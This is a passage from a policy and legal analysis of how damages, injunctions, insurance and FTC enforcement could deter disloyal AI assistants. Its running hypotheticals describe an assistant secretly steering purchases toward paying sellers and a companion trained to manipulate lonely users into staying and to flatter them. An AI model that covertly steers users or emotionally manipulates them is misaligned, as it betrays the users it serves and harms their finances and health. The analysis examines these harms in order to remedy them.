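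Even a perfect estimate of the profit would help the lonely user very little. If she paid $10 a month and the design kept her subscribed for six extra months, the profit from her is at most $60. Fee forfeiture might be simpler. In *Burrow v. Arce* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court held that lawyers who seriously breach their duty of loyalty may have to return some or all of their fees, even if the client cannot prove damage. A court that treated the provider as a fiduciary could order a refund of subscriptions on the same reasoning, though a refund would not compensate her for her illness.

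### The constitutional limit on punitive damages

An award of twenty times the harm would offset a 5% chance of enforcement, but the Constitution rarely allows one that large. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a car buyer received $4,000 because BMW had not told him that his new car had been repainted, and the Alabama courts added $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court found the $2 million grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it added that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional, and that one to one might be the limit when compensation is substantial.

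The steering provider would expect to pay $125 million if punitive damages were nine times compensation and $25 million if they equaled it, both less than its gain. In the dependence case, the design earns $50 million a year and 100 users suffer harm worth $1 million each. Punitive damages of nine times compensation would raise the expected liability to $50 million, equal to the design's yearly earnings. But $1 million is substantial compensation, so a lower ratio is more likely. The *K.G.M.* jury awarded equal amounts of punitive damages and compensation.

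In *Gore*, the Court said hard-to-detect harm may justify a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. A federal appeals court relied on similar reasoning in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), where a motel had knowingly rented out rooms infested with bedbugs. The jury awarded two guests $5,000 each in compensation and $186,000 each in punitive damages, a ratio of 37 to one. Judge Richard Posner upheld the award, partly because the harm to each guest was small and a motel that often escapes liability should pay more when it is caught.

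A single steered buyer could cite *Mathias*, but a class would find it harder to rely on that case, because 10 million claims of $25 add up to $250 million, which a judge may well call substantial. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the Exxon Valdez oil spill case, the Supreme Court cut punitive damages from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million, the amount of the compensation. The Court was applying maritime law, but it remarked that the constitutional limit in a class case of that size might also be one to one. A buyer who sues alone can't collect punitive damages for harm to buyers who never sued, because *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) forbids a jury to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case.

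### What an order about a model could contain

A court can grant an injunction without putting a monetary value on the harm. The most detailed proposal for remedies against AI companies is *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Tech Justice Law and a research centre at the University of Southern California. It reviews nearly 100 earlier remedies and concludes that money alone had not ended entrenched practices in the tobacco, opioid and e-cigarette industries. Tech Justice Law represents people who are suing chatbot companies, so it has an interest in ambitious remedies. The review also provides more evidence of what companies agreed to do than of whether it worked.

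In the dependence case, an order based on their proposals could:

- prohibit replies that prolong a conversation through emotional manipulation
- limit what the companion remembers about a user between sessions
- end bonuses for staff that depend on how long people use the product
- require the provider to exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months and compare them with everyone else.

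Opioid manufacturers agreed to stop paying staff according to sales volume, a rule similar to the one on bonuses. The comparison group, or holdout, would provide the long-term evidence that companies' short experiments lack. In the steering case, a simpler order could prohibit the provider from giving its assistant any information about commissions.

Chapman and colleagues leave out staff training because it has not been shown to change how companies design products. They also leave out measures that depend on users' consent, because people stop reading the requests. They propose that an independent monitor check compliance and report to the court. The monitor would inspect internal records, interview employees and supervise outside auditors, all at the company's expense. Similar monitors oversee American police departments under court settlements, with uneven results.

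Court orders governing a language model are hard to draft. Federal courts must describe what they prohibit in reasonable detail, so "be loyal" would be too vague. "Never make a user feel guilty for leaving" is clear, but no provider can guarantee it, because a model's replies vary. A court could instead set a maximum rate of manipulative replies to users who say goodbye. If a monitor tested 300 goodbyes and found no manipulation, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. It would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model.

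The order would also have to cover later models. Tech Justice Law describes its October 2026 suits as concerning the design of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT eight months earlier. Some remedies require a company to delete a model built with unlawfully obtained data, as the drugstore chain Rite Aid agreed to do with its facial recognition system. Chapman and colleagues concede that confirming such a deletion is technically difficult.

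Private plaintiffs face further limits. To get an injunction in federal court, a user must show that she is likely to be harmed again, which is hard if she has deleted the app. The Supreme Court also held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that a federal injunction should go no further than the plaintiffs need, so a provider that lost to one buyer might be able to comply by switching off paid preferences only on her account. A class action or a state court could offer broader relief, but a private lawyer may not want to supervise a company for ten years. Chapman and colleagues think state attorneys general and agencies are better placed to enforce orders that require continuing measurement.

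A monitored injunction gives the provider more reason to comply, because it makes the next breach much more likely to be discovered and a company that disobeys can be fined for contempt of court. But somebody has to discover the first breach before monitoring can begin.

### Evidence from medicine and industry

Medicine is the best-studied test of whether liability changes conduct, and there too, negligence rarely leads to a claim. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared hospital records with malpractice claims in New York and found that only eight of 280 patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. After adjusting for how the researchers chose the records, the rate was about 1.5%. Shavell's theory would predict little deterrence at that rate.

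Malpractice liability appears to change how doctors practise, though studies differ on whether this helps patients. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over bad care but their family members could. Treating patients who could not sue cost about 5% less, with no measurable difference in how they fared. That suggests the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors order extra care, some of it wasteful. Zabinski and Black (2022) found evidence that liability protects patients. After five states capped malpractice damages in the mid-2000s, preventable injuries in their hospitals became more common relative to states without new caps.

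These results may not carry over to AI companies. A doctor who is sued faces years of worry and damage to her own reputation, so she may take more care than the expected award would justify. A large company can treat lawsuits as a cost. Shapira and Zingales (2017) used internal documents to examine why the chemical company DuPont kept releasing a toxic chemical from its Teflon plant in West Virginia, which eventually cost it about $1 billion. They ruled out ignorance and bad management as explanations. They estimated that polluting was the profitable choice as long as DuPont thought its chance of being caught was below roughly one in five. They also concluded that lawsuits, regulation and reputation had all failed because DuPont controlled most of the information. The steering provider also controls most of the information about what it does.

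A single verdict can be small to such a company. Meta's share of the *K.G.M.* award, including punitive damages, was $4.2 million, or about 35 minutes of profit at its 2024 rate. The verdict matters to Meta mainly because thousands of other plaintiffs could use the same evidence.

### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

Both companies changed their products soon after families sued, but other pressures were building at the same time.

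| Date | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds safeguards for minors and a notice after an hour's use | Megan Garcia sues the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families sue; Texas opens an investigation |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users | Users complain and mock it online |
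| August 2025 | OpenAI adds reminders to take a break | Press reports of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines sue in August; the FTC opens an inquiry |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | More suits; the FTC inquiry; California's companion law; a Senate bill to ban companions for minors |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Seven more suits in November; few users still choose the model |

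The argument that lawsuits change company conduct rests on the timing and content of the changes. Character.AI announced its October 2024 safeguards on the day Garcia filed her complaint, and OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines filed theirs. Both sets of changes addressed what the families had alleged. But publicity alone can evidently produce quick changes too. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, although no family had yet sued it over a death, and Meta deleted the passage allowing "romantic or sensual" chats with children after Reuters asked about it.

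Character.AI's decision on minors was the most costly of these changes and the hardest to explain. The company announced it on 29 October 2025, 16 days after California's governor signed the companion law and one day after senators introduced their bill. California's law did not require it to exclude minors, so compliance does not fully explain the decision. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, but a company being sued has little reason to credit the plaintiffs in public.

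These explanations overlap because the suits created much of the publicity. Garcia's complaint made her son's messages public, and she then campaigned for California's law. Without the suits, reporters and legislators would have had much less information. The dates can't show how much each pressure contributed, but they make it unlikely that the expected cost of damages was the only cause.

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, after Character.AI had ended chats for minors. The companies did not publish the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the settlements required further changes.

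Almost all of the changes protect minors or people in crisis. An adult who is lonely but not suicidal would notice little difference, and the provider of her AI companion could still train it to keep her talking. Customers' demands also conflicted with the safety changes. When OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users missed its warmth that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

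### When companies do too much, or the wrong thing

Liability can also make companies withdraw products that people want. Illinois's biometric privacy law helped to end Facebook's facial recognition in photographs, which the company shut down in November 2021, nine months after a judge approved the $650 million settlement. But Google also kept users in Illinois from matching their selfies with famous paintings, and Sony would not sell its robot dog there because the dog recognises faces, though neither product was an obvious threat. It is harder to judge whether Character.AI overreacted by excluding minors, because nobody has measured how many teenagers its AI companions helped.

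Suppliers may withdraw as well. In the early 1990s, patients sued DuPont over faulty jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of its Teflon. DuPont won nearly all the cases but stopped supplying materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022) found that new patents for implants then fell by about a third compared with patents for other medical devices. A company that licenses its model to makers of AI companions might also decide to withdraw. Moderate liability, however, seems to encourage research. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that manufacturers with average liability costs spent about 15% more on research than they would have without those costs, and that only very high costs reduced research spending.

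Companies may instead respond with useless warnings, which cost less. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that can cause cancer or birth defects, and it gives private plaintiffs a quarter of any penalty. Businesses put up so many signs that people stopped noticing them, and in 2018 a judge ruled that even coffee needed a warning. The state exempted coffee the following year. Still, when researchers from the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed people at 32 companies, about three quarters said the law had led them to remove chemicals from their products. A loyalty statute that accepted disclosure as a complete defence would probably produce many more warnings than changes in company conduct.

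The most damaging response would be for companies to stop looking for harm, as van der Merwe and colleagues feared. Chapman and colleagues report that technology companies are already cutting research into the risks of their own products because plaintiffs have used such research against them. A court can order a company that loses a lawsuit to resume the research, but the first users to sue have to win without it.

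## Whether insurance supports or weakens private enforcement

When a provider buys liability insurance, the insurer usually agrees to defend it against covered claims and to pay any damages up to a limit. A user who wins against a company with few assets can then collect from its insurer, and lawyers are more willing to take her case if they know someone can pay. But insurance also gives the company less reason to avoid harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the provider in the steering case could insure itself fully, at a premium that didn't depend on how its assistant chose products, the $12.5 million it would otherwise expect to pay would no longer deter it.

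### Insurers as private regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can reduce moral hazard and sometimes regulate safety better than the government does. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they explain that an insurer profits from any loss it prevents after selling a policy, and that competition pushes it to find cheap precautions. Insurers can charge careful customers less, send inspectors, refuse to cover certain conduct, and reject a claim if the customer lied on the application. For example, pollution insurers send engineers to check how landfills are built, and product liability insurers review designs and warnings.

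Ben-Shahar and Logue also compare liability insurers with victims' own insurers. A health insurer rarely knows which products its members use, so it can't charge more to people who use dangerous ones. The lonely user's health insurer would pay for her treatment without learning that she had an AI companion, whereas the provider's liability insurer could ask how the company trained the companion.

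Lawyers offer a closer comparison because they already owe a duty of loyalty. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) includes them in its study of the tools insurers use against moral hazard. Insurers commonly ask law firms how they check for conflicts of interest before taking a client. These questions help catch conflicts a firm has overlooked, but a lawyer who secretly takes commissions won't disclose them, and malpractice policies generally exclude dishonesty.

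Sceptics reply that most of these tools only offset the carelessness that insurance causes. A discount for careful customers may make them as careful as they would have been without insurance, but no more so. To make them more careful than that, an insurer has to know which precautions work and check that customers take them. Ben-Shahar and Logue's best evidence comes from workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work. They cite studies suggesting that workplaces became safer when insurers based premiums on each employer's record. But workplace injuries are frequent and visible, so an insurer can compare one employer with another.

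Nobody has comparable records for disloyalty. To price the risk, an insurer would need the same commission contracts, system prompts, training objectives and records of rejected offers that a plaintiff would seek in discovery. It would also need to know how users of different versions of an assistant fared over a year or more, how often disloyalty leads to claims and what those claims cost. Few AI cases have reached a verdict, and companies often keep settlements secret.

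Even an insurer with perfect information would base premiums on expected claims, so harm that nobody discovers wouldn't raise them. At an enforcement probability of 5%, a fair premium for the steering provider is $12.5 million plus the insurer's costs, which the provider could pay out of its $150 million gain. If the insurer can't tell which companies steer, and one in ten does, it might charge each of them $1.25 million. The disloyal provider would then pay a tenth of its own expected liability, and honest ones would pay the rest.

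An insurer could also save money by making users less likely to sue. It might recommend that the company add an arbitration clause or a vague disclosure instead of ending hidden commissions. It might also hesitate to audit the assistant, because a plaintiff could demand the report.

### Hartford v. Instagram

When a lawsuit blames a product's design, insurers may refuse to defend the company that made it. Meta asked its insurers to defend it in the social media litigation, which includes about 3,400 complaints on behalf of individual children, about 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and claims by 43 states. The insurers rejected most of these requests. They agreed to defend some of the individual claims but reserved the right to argue later that they owed nothing.

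In November 2024 Hartford, whose companies had insured Facebook and Instagram in their early years, asked a court in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, to declare that it had no duty to defend Meta. Insurers in the Chubb group made the same request. Meta asked the court to wait until the underlying cases were over, because it did not want to litigate against its insurers and the plaintiffs at the same time or risk findings about its intentions that the plaintiffs could use. On 27 February 2026, in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC*, Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court refused to wait. He said he only had to compare the complaints with the policies, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

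The policies covered bodily injury caused by an "occurrence", which both sides agreed meant an accident. Under California law, which governed the dispute, an act the company meant to do is not an accident just because it did not mean to hurt anyone. Rennie therefore first asked whether the complaints alleged anything other than deliberate conduct. In one case he relied on, a homeowner hired contractors to cut down trees that she wrongly believed were on her land. Her mistake did not make the damage an accident, although damage from a worker dropping a chainsaw might have been one.

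The plaintiffs alleged that Meta had designed its platforms to maximise engagement, and Rennie concluded that this was not an accident. Many of them had sued for negligence, but he considered the conduct they described instead of the legal label. He read the allegation that Meta "should have known" of the danger to mean only that its deliberate choices carried a foreseeable risk. He also rejected the failure-to-warn claims as a basis for coverage, because they amounted to claims that Meta had misrepresented its products' safety, and California courts do not treat misrepresentation as an accident. He noted in a footnote that such claims might sometimes provide a separate basis for coverage, but Meta had focused its arguments on design.

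Rennie then asked whether an independent, unforeseen event had caused the harm. Meta pointed to harmful posts by its users. Rennie compared the case to one in which insurers owed an opioid distributor no defence, even though doctors and pharmacists had stood between the distributor and the people who became addicted. Meta had allegedly built its platforms to deliver engaging posts, so it was no surprise that some of those posts did harm.

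Less than a month later, the jury in *K.G.M.* found Meta negligent, and Meta argued that this showed its conduct could have been accidental. Rennie disagreed in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026). He wrote that a company can be negligent without causing an "accident" in the insurance sense, and that the duty to defend depends on the allegations and what the insurers knew when Meta first asked for help. He entered a partial final judgment so that Meta could appeal. Chubb's claim to recover the defence costs it has already paid will wait for the result of the appeal. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026), Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 11 June. The appeal appears to be still pending.

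The February ruling concerns only the cost of Meta's defence. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) notes that deciding whether the insurers must pay damages could require evidence about what happened. But insurers normally have to defend claims that might be covered and pay damages only for claims that are covered. If the ruling stands, Meta's insurers are therefore unlikely to have to pay damages for the same claims.

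Malone and O'Neill (2026) warn in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* that the court's reasoning could exclude from coverage the unintended results of deliberate business decisions, which they call the core of insurance. They work for a law firm that represents policyholders, so they have an interest in a broad duty to defend. They also think later courts may limit the ruling to products that encourage online engagement. Even then, the ruling would apply to an AI companion trained to retain users. Courts in some other states ask instead whether the company expected or intended the injury, which could lead to a different result.

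### Why disloyalty is hard to insure

The evidence that best proves disloyalty also gives an insurer its best reason not to pay. In the dependence case, the user might find an internal report showing that the provider chose a version of its AI companion because lonely people kept using it longer. The report would strengthen her claim against the provider, but it would also help the insurer argue that the harm was not an accident.

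Lawyers who sue over online products have another reason to blame the design. *Meta's insurers already won't defend it* (Recamara, 2026) explains that complaints about design generally avoid Section 230's protection for other people's content, but also help insurers argue that the company acted intentionally. A lawyer who sues a small provider might therefore prefer to allege an error, such as a software fault that switched off the suicide protocol. That would keep the insurer involved, but the claim would no longer be about loyalty.

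State law can limit what insurance covers, whatever the policy promises. California law forbids insurers to cover a company's wilful wrongdoing, and its courts do not let companies insure against punitive damages or an order to give back wrongful profits. Other states are more permissive, such as Delaware, which allows insurance for punitive damages. Where these limits apply, the provider must pay punitive damages and give back wrongful profits with its own money.

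A rich provider without insurance bears the full expected cost of its disloyalty, so the lack of insurance does not weaken the threat of a lawsuit. But if the provider is poor, its victims may not be paid in full. Suppose ten users of an AI companion each win $1 million from a start-up that has $3 million and no insurance. They would receive at most 30 cents on the dollar, and less once the start-up had paid its own lawyers. Lawyers who expected that result might not take the cases, which would make enforcement against small providers less likely.

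Careless companies may lose their insurance cover too. A start-up that trains its AI companion on users' ratings, unaware that this encourages flattery, has still chosen its training method deliberately. On Rennie's reasoning, an insurer could refuse to defend the start-up if the harm was a foreseeable result. Users would then have no insurer to collect from, even though the start-up never meant to exploit them.

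### Losses that general liability policies never covered

An ordinary commercial general liability policy would not help the buyers in the steering case, even if the steering were accidental. It covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a list of wrongs that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. It does not cover a purely financial loss such as overpaying by $25. The Delaware Supreme Court applied this limit strictly in 2022, when it held that Chubb had no duty to defend the pharmacy chain Rite Aid against counties seeking the cost of responding to the opioid epidemic. The court treated the counties' losses as economic, even though other people's injuries had caused them.

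Depression is less certain to qualify, because many courts, including California's, generally do not count emotional harm as bodily injury unless the person also suffers physical harm. An insurer could therefore contest the lonely user's claim even if the companion had isolated her by mistake. A suicide or a physical injury would meet the bodily injury requirement.

Technology companies often buy a separate errors-and-omissions policy, which covers customers' financial losses from mistakes in a product or service. If a shopping assistant missed a $425 offer because it misread a web page, this policy might pay. These policies usually exclude deliberate dishonesty, so the policy would probably not pay if the assistant ignored the offer because its provider had a secret deal with another seller.

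### The new exclusions for generative AI

Since January 2026, insurers have been able to exclude claims about generative AI from general liability policies by adding one of three standard forms. The forms come from ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard wording for American insurers. The table follows Verisk's descriptions in Insurance Journal, but the examples in the last column are hypothetical.

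| Form | Where it applies | What it removes | A claim it could exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability cover | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A family sues over a suicide that followed conversations with a companion |
| CG 40 48 | General liability cover | Personal and advertising injury only | A chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage | A chatbot sold as a product gives advice that injures a user |

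Each form excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI. The forms define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents. That definition would include most AI companions and shopping assistants. The exclusions would also affect businesses that merely use AI, such as a retailer that puts another company's chatbot on its website.

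The forms do not affect the steered buyers, whose losses were not covered anyway. In the dependence case, CG 40 47 or CG 35 08 could remove cover even for an injury the provider caused by accident, while CG 40 48 would leave that cover in place.

The forms are optional, and nobody has published how many insurers use them. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know the number. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the forms, a step that often comes before adoption. She thought competition might discourage some insurers, since a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive. Big "I" quotes a forecast that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately, but it came from the co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover.

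The insurer Berkley has written a broader exclusion for other kinds of policy, including errors-and-omissions and directors-and-officers insurance. It applies to claims over the use or development of AI, including the breach of any legal duty concerning its use. A loyalty claim would fall within that wording, even if the provider had merely overlooked a conflict of interest.

Insurers can also remove AI cover without a prominent exclusion. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, explains that older policies often covered AI because they did not mention it. Insurers are now changing definitions and other terms as well as adding exclusions, so a company may not learn that it has lost cover until it makes a claim.

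### How the largest developers cover themselves

In October 2025, Dey reported for Reuters, citing the *Financial Times*, that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. This is the best-known figure for a large developer's insurance, but another source told the *Financial Times* that the true amount was much lower. Everyone the newspaper consulted agreed that the cover fell far short of what the lawsuits against OpenAI could cost. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry lacked the capacity to insure companies that build AI models.

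OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself and discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Anthropic was using some of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In May 2026, EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* still relied on the 2025 reporting, and no newer figure for OpenAI's cover has become public.

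The companies' own resources have changed much more. EconoFact described AI companies as dependent on venture funds and insurance to pay for lawsuits. In November 2026, Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to the Associated Press, or about 270 times the disputed $300 million. A company with that much money can pay ordinary compensation in the steering case without insurance. It can even pay the $5 billion award that would offset a 5% chance of enforcement.

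Self-insurance avoids moral hazard because the company bears its own losses. A captive insurer may spread the cost over several years, but the money still comes from the same business. Any reserves the captive must keep may also protect victims if the parent company fails. However, a self-insured company has no outside insurer with a reason to inspect it. The largest providers, whose assistants reach the most users, are therefore the least likely to have insurers acting as private regulators.

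### Policies written for AI

Some insurers see the exclusions as an opportunity. Munich Re and Armilla already offer cover for generative AI, as does Testudo. According to Big "I", Testudo's policy covers other people's financial losses from negligent errors in an AI system's output, as well as bodily injury, property damage, defamation and accidental disclosure of data. A retailer could buy it to cover another company's chatbot that it uses for customer service. If the chatbot quoted a wrong price, the policy might pay the customer's loss, which a general liability policy would not.

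At launch, Testudo's policy was not available to companies that develop generative AI or customise a model to build their own product. This excluded many of the providers that decide which behaviour an assistant's training rewards. The policy covers financial loss from negligence, so a retailer that secretly told its chatbot to favour certain sellers would struggle to claim.

Big "I" also reports that Testudo promises not to require "invasive, time-consuming audits". That makes the policy easier to sell but omits the inspections that Ben-Shahar and Logue expect insurers to use. Testudo instead offers reports on a company's exposure and monitors AI litigation, which may help a customer avoid lawsuits without revealing whether its assistant is disloyal. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with audits against its own standard.

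The AI insurance market could improve with experience, as cyber insurance did. EconoFact notes that insurers at first lacked reliable data on computer attacks but became better at covering claims and recommending precautions as incidents accumulated. Disloyalty is harder to detect, however. A company usually notices a ransomware attack, but an assistant's hidden preference for certain sellers may never produce a claim. Insurers would therefore learn little about disloyalty unless providers had to disclose their conflicts of interest.

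### Making insurance compulsory

Lawmakers could require providers to carry insurance, as most US states do with drivers. Weil, who wants liability to be the main check on AI, supports such a requirement for developers. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compensation for death or injury capped at €2 million. The European Commission left the requirement out of its 2022 proposal on AI liability.

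Compulsory insurance would do most for users harmed by small providers. If the start-up with $3 million had to carry a $10 million policy that covered the claims, all ten users could be paid in full, and lawyers would have more reason to take their cases. But Shavell's work on companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause shows that the effect on how much care providers take depends on what insurers can observe. If insurers can check a provider's precautions and set premiums accordingly, the provider has a reason to take more care. Otherwise, a provider that had its own assets at risk before it was insured has less reason to take care, because the insurer pays the claims.

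An ordinary policy also excludes deliberate wrongdoing, so it would not cover the breaches that a loyalty statute targets. Lawmakers would have to require insurers to pay users anyway and let the insurers recover the money from the provider. British motor insurance works in a similar way. In *Hardy v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (1964), a driver injured a security officer by deliberately driving off while the officer was holding on to the van. The court held that the industry's compensation fund had to pay the officer, even though the driver could not have claimed on a policy for his own crime.

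The Employee Retirement Income Security Act, the model for the HAI proposal, provides a closer precedent. People who handle a retirement plan's money must generally have a bond that repays the plan if they take its money through fraud or dishonesty. The bond must equal at least 10% of the money they handle, usually up to $500,000. The Act also lets a plan buy liability insurance for its fiduciaries, but only if the insurer can recover its payments from a fiduciary who breaches their duty. The plan gets its money back, and the disloyal person still bears the cost if they can afford it.

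A similar bond could suit a small provider whose assistant spends its users' money, since the required amount could rise with the value of the purchases. The amount would be harder to set for an AI companion, because the number of users is a poor guide to how many will become ill. Insurers might also refuse to cover any start-up whose training they couldn't check. They would then be deciding who may enter the market, and could shut out honest newcomers while large companies insured themselves.

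The requirement would make little difference in the steering case if the provider is already rich enough to pay $250 million.

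## What regulators and attorneys general can do

A private suit over disloyalty can fail before a court considers whether the assistant was disloyal. The user may not suspect anything, may lack the documents to write an adequate complaint, or may have only $25 at stake. Government enforcers avoid several of these problems.

The FTC and most state attorneys general can demand documents and sworn testimony before they decide whether to sue. An investigator who suspected the provider in the steering case could immediately ask for its commission contracts and system prompts, whereas a private lawyer usually has to survive a motion to dismiss first. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC question companies about their business even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. It could send the same questions about commissions to every large provider of shopping assistants, which would raise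 the chance that anyone discovers the steering above 20%.

A public enforcer can bring one suit that covers many buyers without certifying a class, and it doesn't have to find a buyer who can prove a loss. Arbitration clauses in buyers' contracts don't stop the government from suing. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court let a federal agency seek money for a worker who had agreed to arbitrate, because the agency itself had not agreed to do so.

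States can also seek a penalty for each violation, regardless of how much the victims lost. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500. If 1.2 million of the steered buyers lived in California, roughly the state's share of the US population, the maximum would be $3 billion, enough to cancel the provider's gain even at p = 5%. A judge could order far less. But the provider would owe the penalty even if no buyer filed a claim, so the low claims rates of class actions would not weaken the deterrent. The buyers would get nothing unless the state also won refunds.

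### The two cases under the FTC's tests

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. An omission can be enough, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
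- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

The steering provider would probably violate both rules. Buyers can reasonably expect an assistant that spends their money to look for a good price, and most would want to know that a seller was paying to be chosen. The FTC brought a similar case in 2020 against LendEdu, a website that compared student loans. The FTC alleged that LendEdu called its rankings objective while selling places in them, and the company paid $350,000 to settle.

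The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness treats a small harm to many people as substantial, so the buyers' combined loss of $250 million would qualify. They could not avoid the cost because they could not see it. Hiding the commissions also gives buyers no benefit that disclosing them would not.

In the dependence case, the FTC would have to rely on unfairness unless the provider had made false claims about mental health. The agency doesn't normally count emotional distress as substantial injury, but it does count risks to health, and depression is an illness.

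The FTC also wouldn't have to identify which users the design made ill, which is the hardest problem in the private suit. It would only have to show that the design is likely to cause depression, though that still requires sound evidence.

The provider would reply that users can close the app, but that argument is weak if the companion pleads with them to stay. The provider would also argue that companionship helps many users. But if a companion not trained for retention comforts people just as well, the retention training adds no benefit to weigh against the harm.

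### What the FTC has done about AI

Most of the FTC's AI cases since 2024 have concerned advertising. Besides its case against DoNotPay, the FTC accused Evolv of exaggerating what its weapons scanners could detect, and Workado of selling a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was 53% accurate in tests. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology vendor, describes a proposed $930,000 settlement from June 2026 that also involved false claims about what AI could do.

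A few cases went beyond advertising. In 2024 the FTC accused NGL, an anonymous messaging app, of sending users fake messages and then charging for hints about who wrote them. It also acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews in bulk.

The FTC came closest to suing over an assistant's conduct in January 2025, when it referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department. The FTC cited risks to young users but published no details, and no public lawsuit appears to have followed. None of these cases involved a claim that an assistant secretly favoured sellers that paid its provider.

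In September 2025 the FTC used its section 6(b) power to question seven companies about AI companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm, especially to children. The answers could supply much of the evidence that the user in the dependence case lacks. But the FTC does not appear to have published findings yet, and its earlier study of social media companies took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024.

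### The proposed statement on steering

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), issued on 1 July 2026, bears more directly on the steering case. It treats steering an AI system's output against consumers' reasonable expectations as potentially deceptive. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts this with the agency's earlier initiatives, which mostly concerned claims about what AI could do.

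*FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that companies have spent years marketing their systems as tools that give the best answer they can. A company that secretly steers its system away from that answer may therefore be deceiving its users.

The FTC was concerned with politics rather than commissions. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the motives the FTC names include complying with state law, responding to public pressure over politically sensitive answers, and promoting the developer's own policy views. But a hidden commission also diverts an assistant from what its user asked for, so the FTC could apply the same reasoning to the steering case.

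The proposal contains a distinction similar to the one between loyalty and care. Spencer Fane (2026), another law firm, points out that wrong answers caused by real technical limits do not by themselves violate the law. Missing a cheaper offer by mistake would therefore be permitted, unless the provider had overstated the assistant's accuracy.

A provider could still protect itself through disclosure. National Law Review's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) explains that the disclosure would have to be prominent and strong enough to correct the impression its marketing created. A vague footnote would probably fail, but a clear label on each sponsored choice might succeed.

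The proposal would not create new law, and the FTC appears not to have adopted a final version since comments closed on 31 July. It is also an uncertain basis for protecting users because President Trump ordered it in December 2025, and the FTC (2026) says in its announcement that federal law may override conflicting state laws, singling out Colorado's AI Act. A state loyalty law should be easier to reconcile with the proposal, because it would require assistants to do what their users expect.

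### Limits on money, staff and independence

The FTC used to recover large sums for victims by going directly to court. It won $1.27 billion this way from a payday lending business that misled borrowers about the cost of their loans. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award because the provision the FTC had relied on allows injunctions but not money.

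To get refunds for the steered buyers, the FTC would now normally have to win an order in its own administrative proceeding, then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It must begin the proceeding within three years of the conduct. If nobody noticed the steering for four years, the FTC would be too late to get refunds for the first year's buyers.

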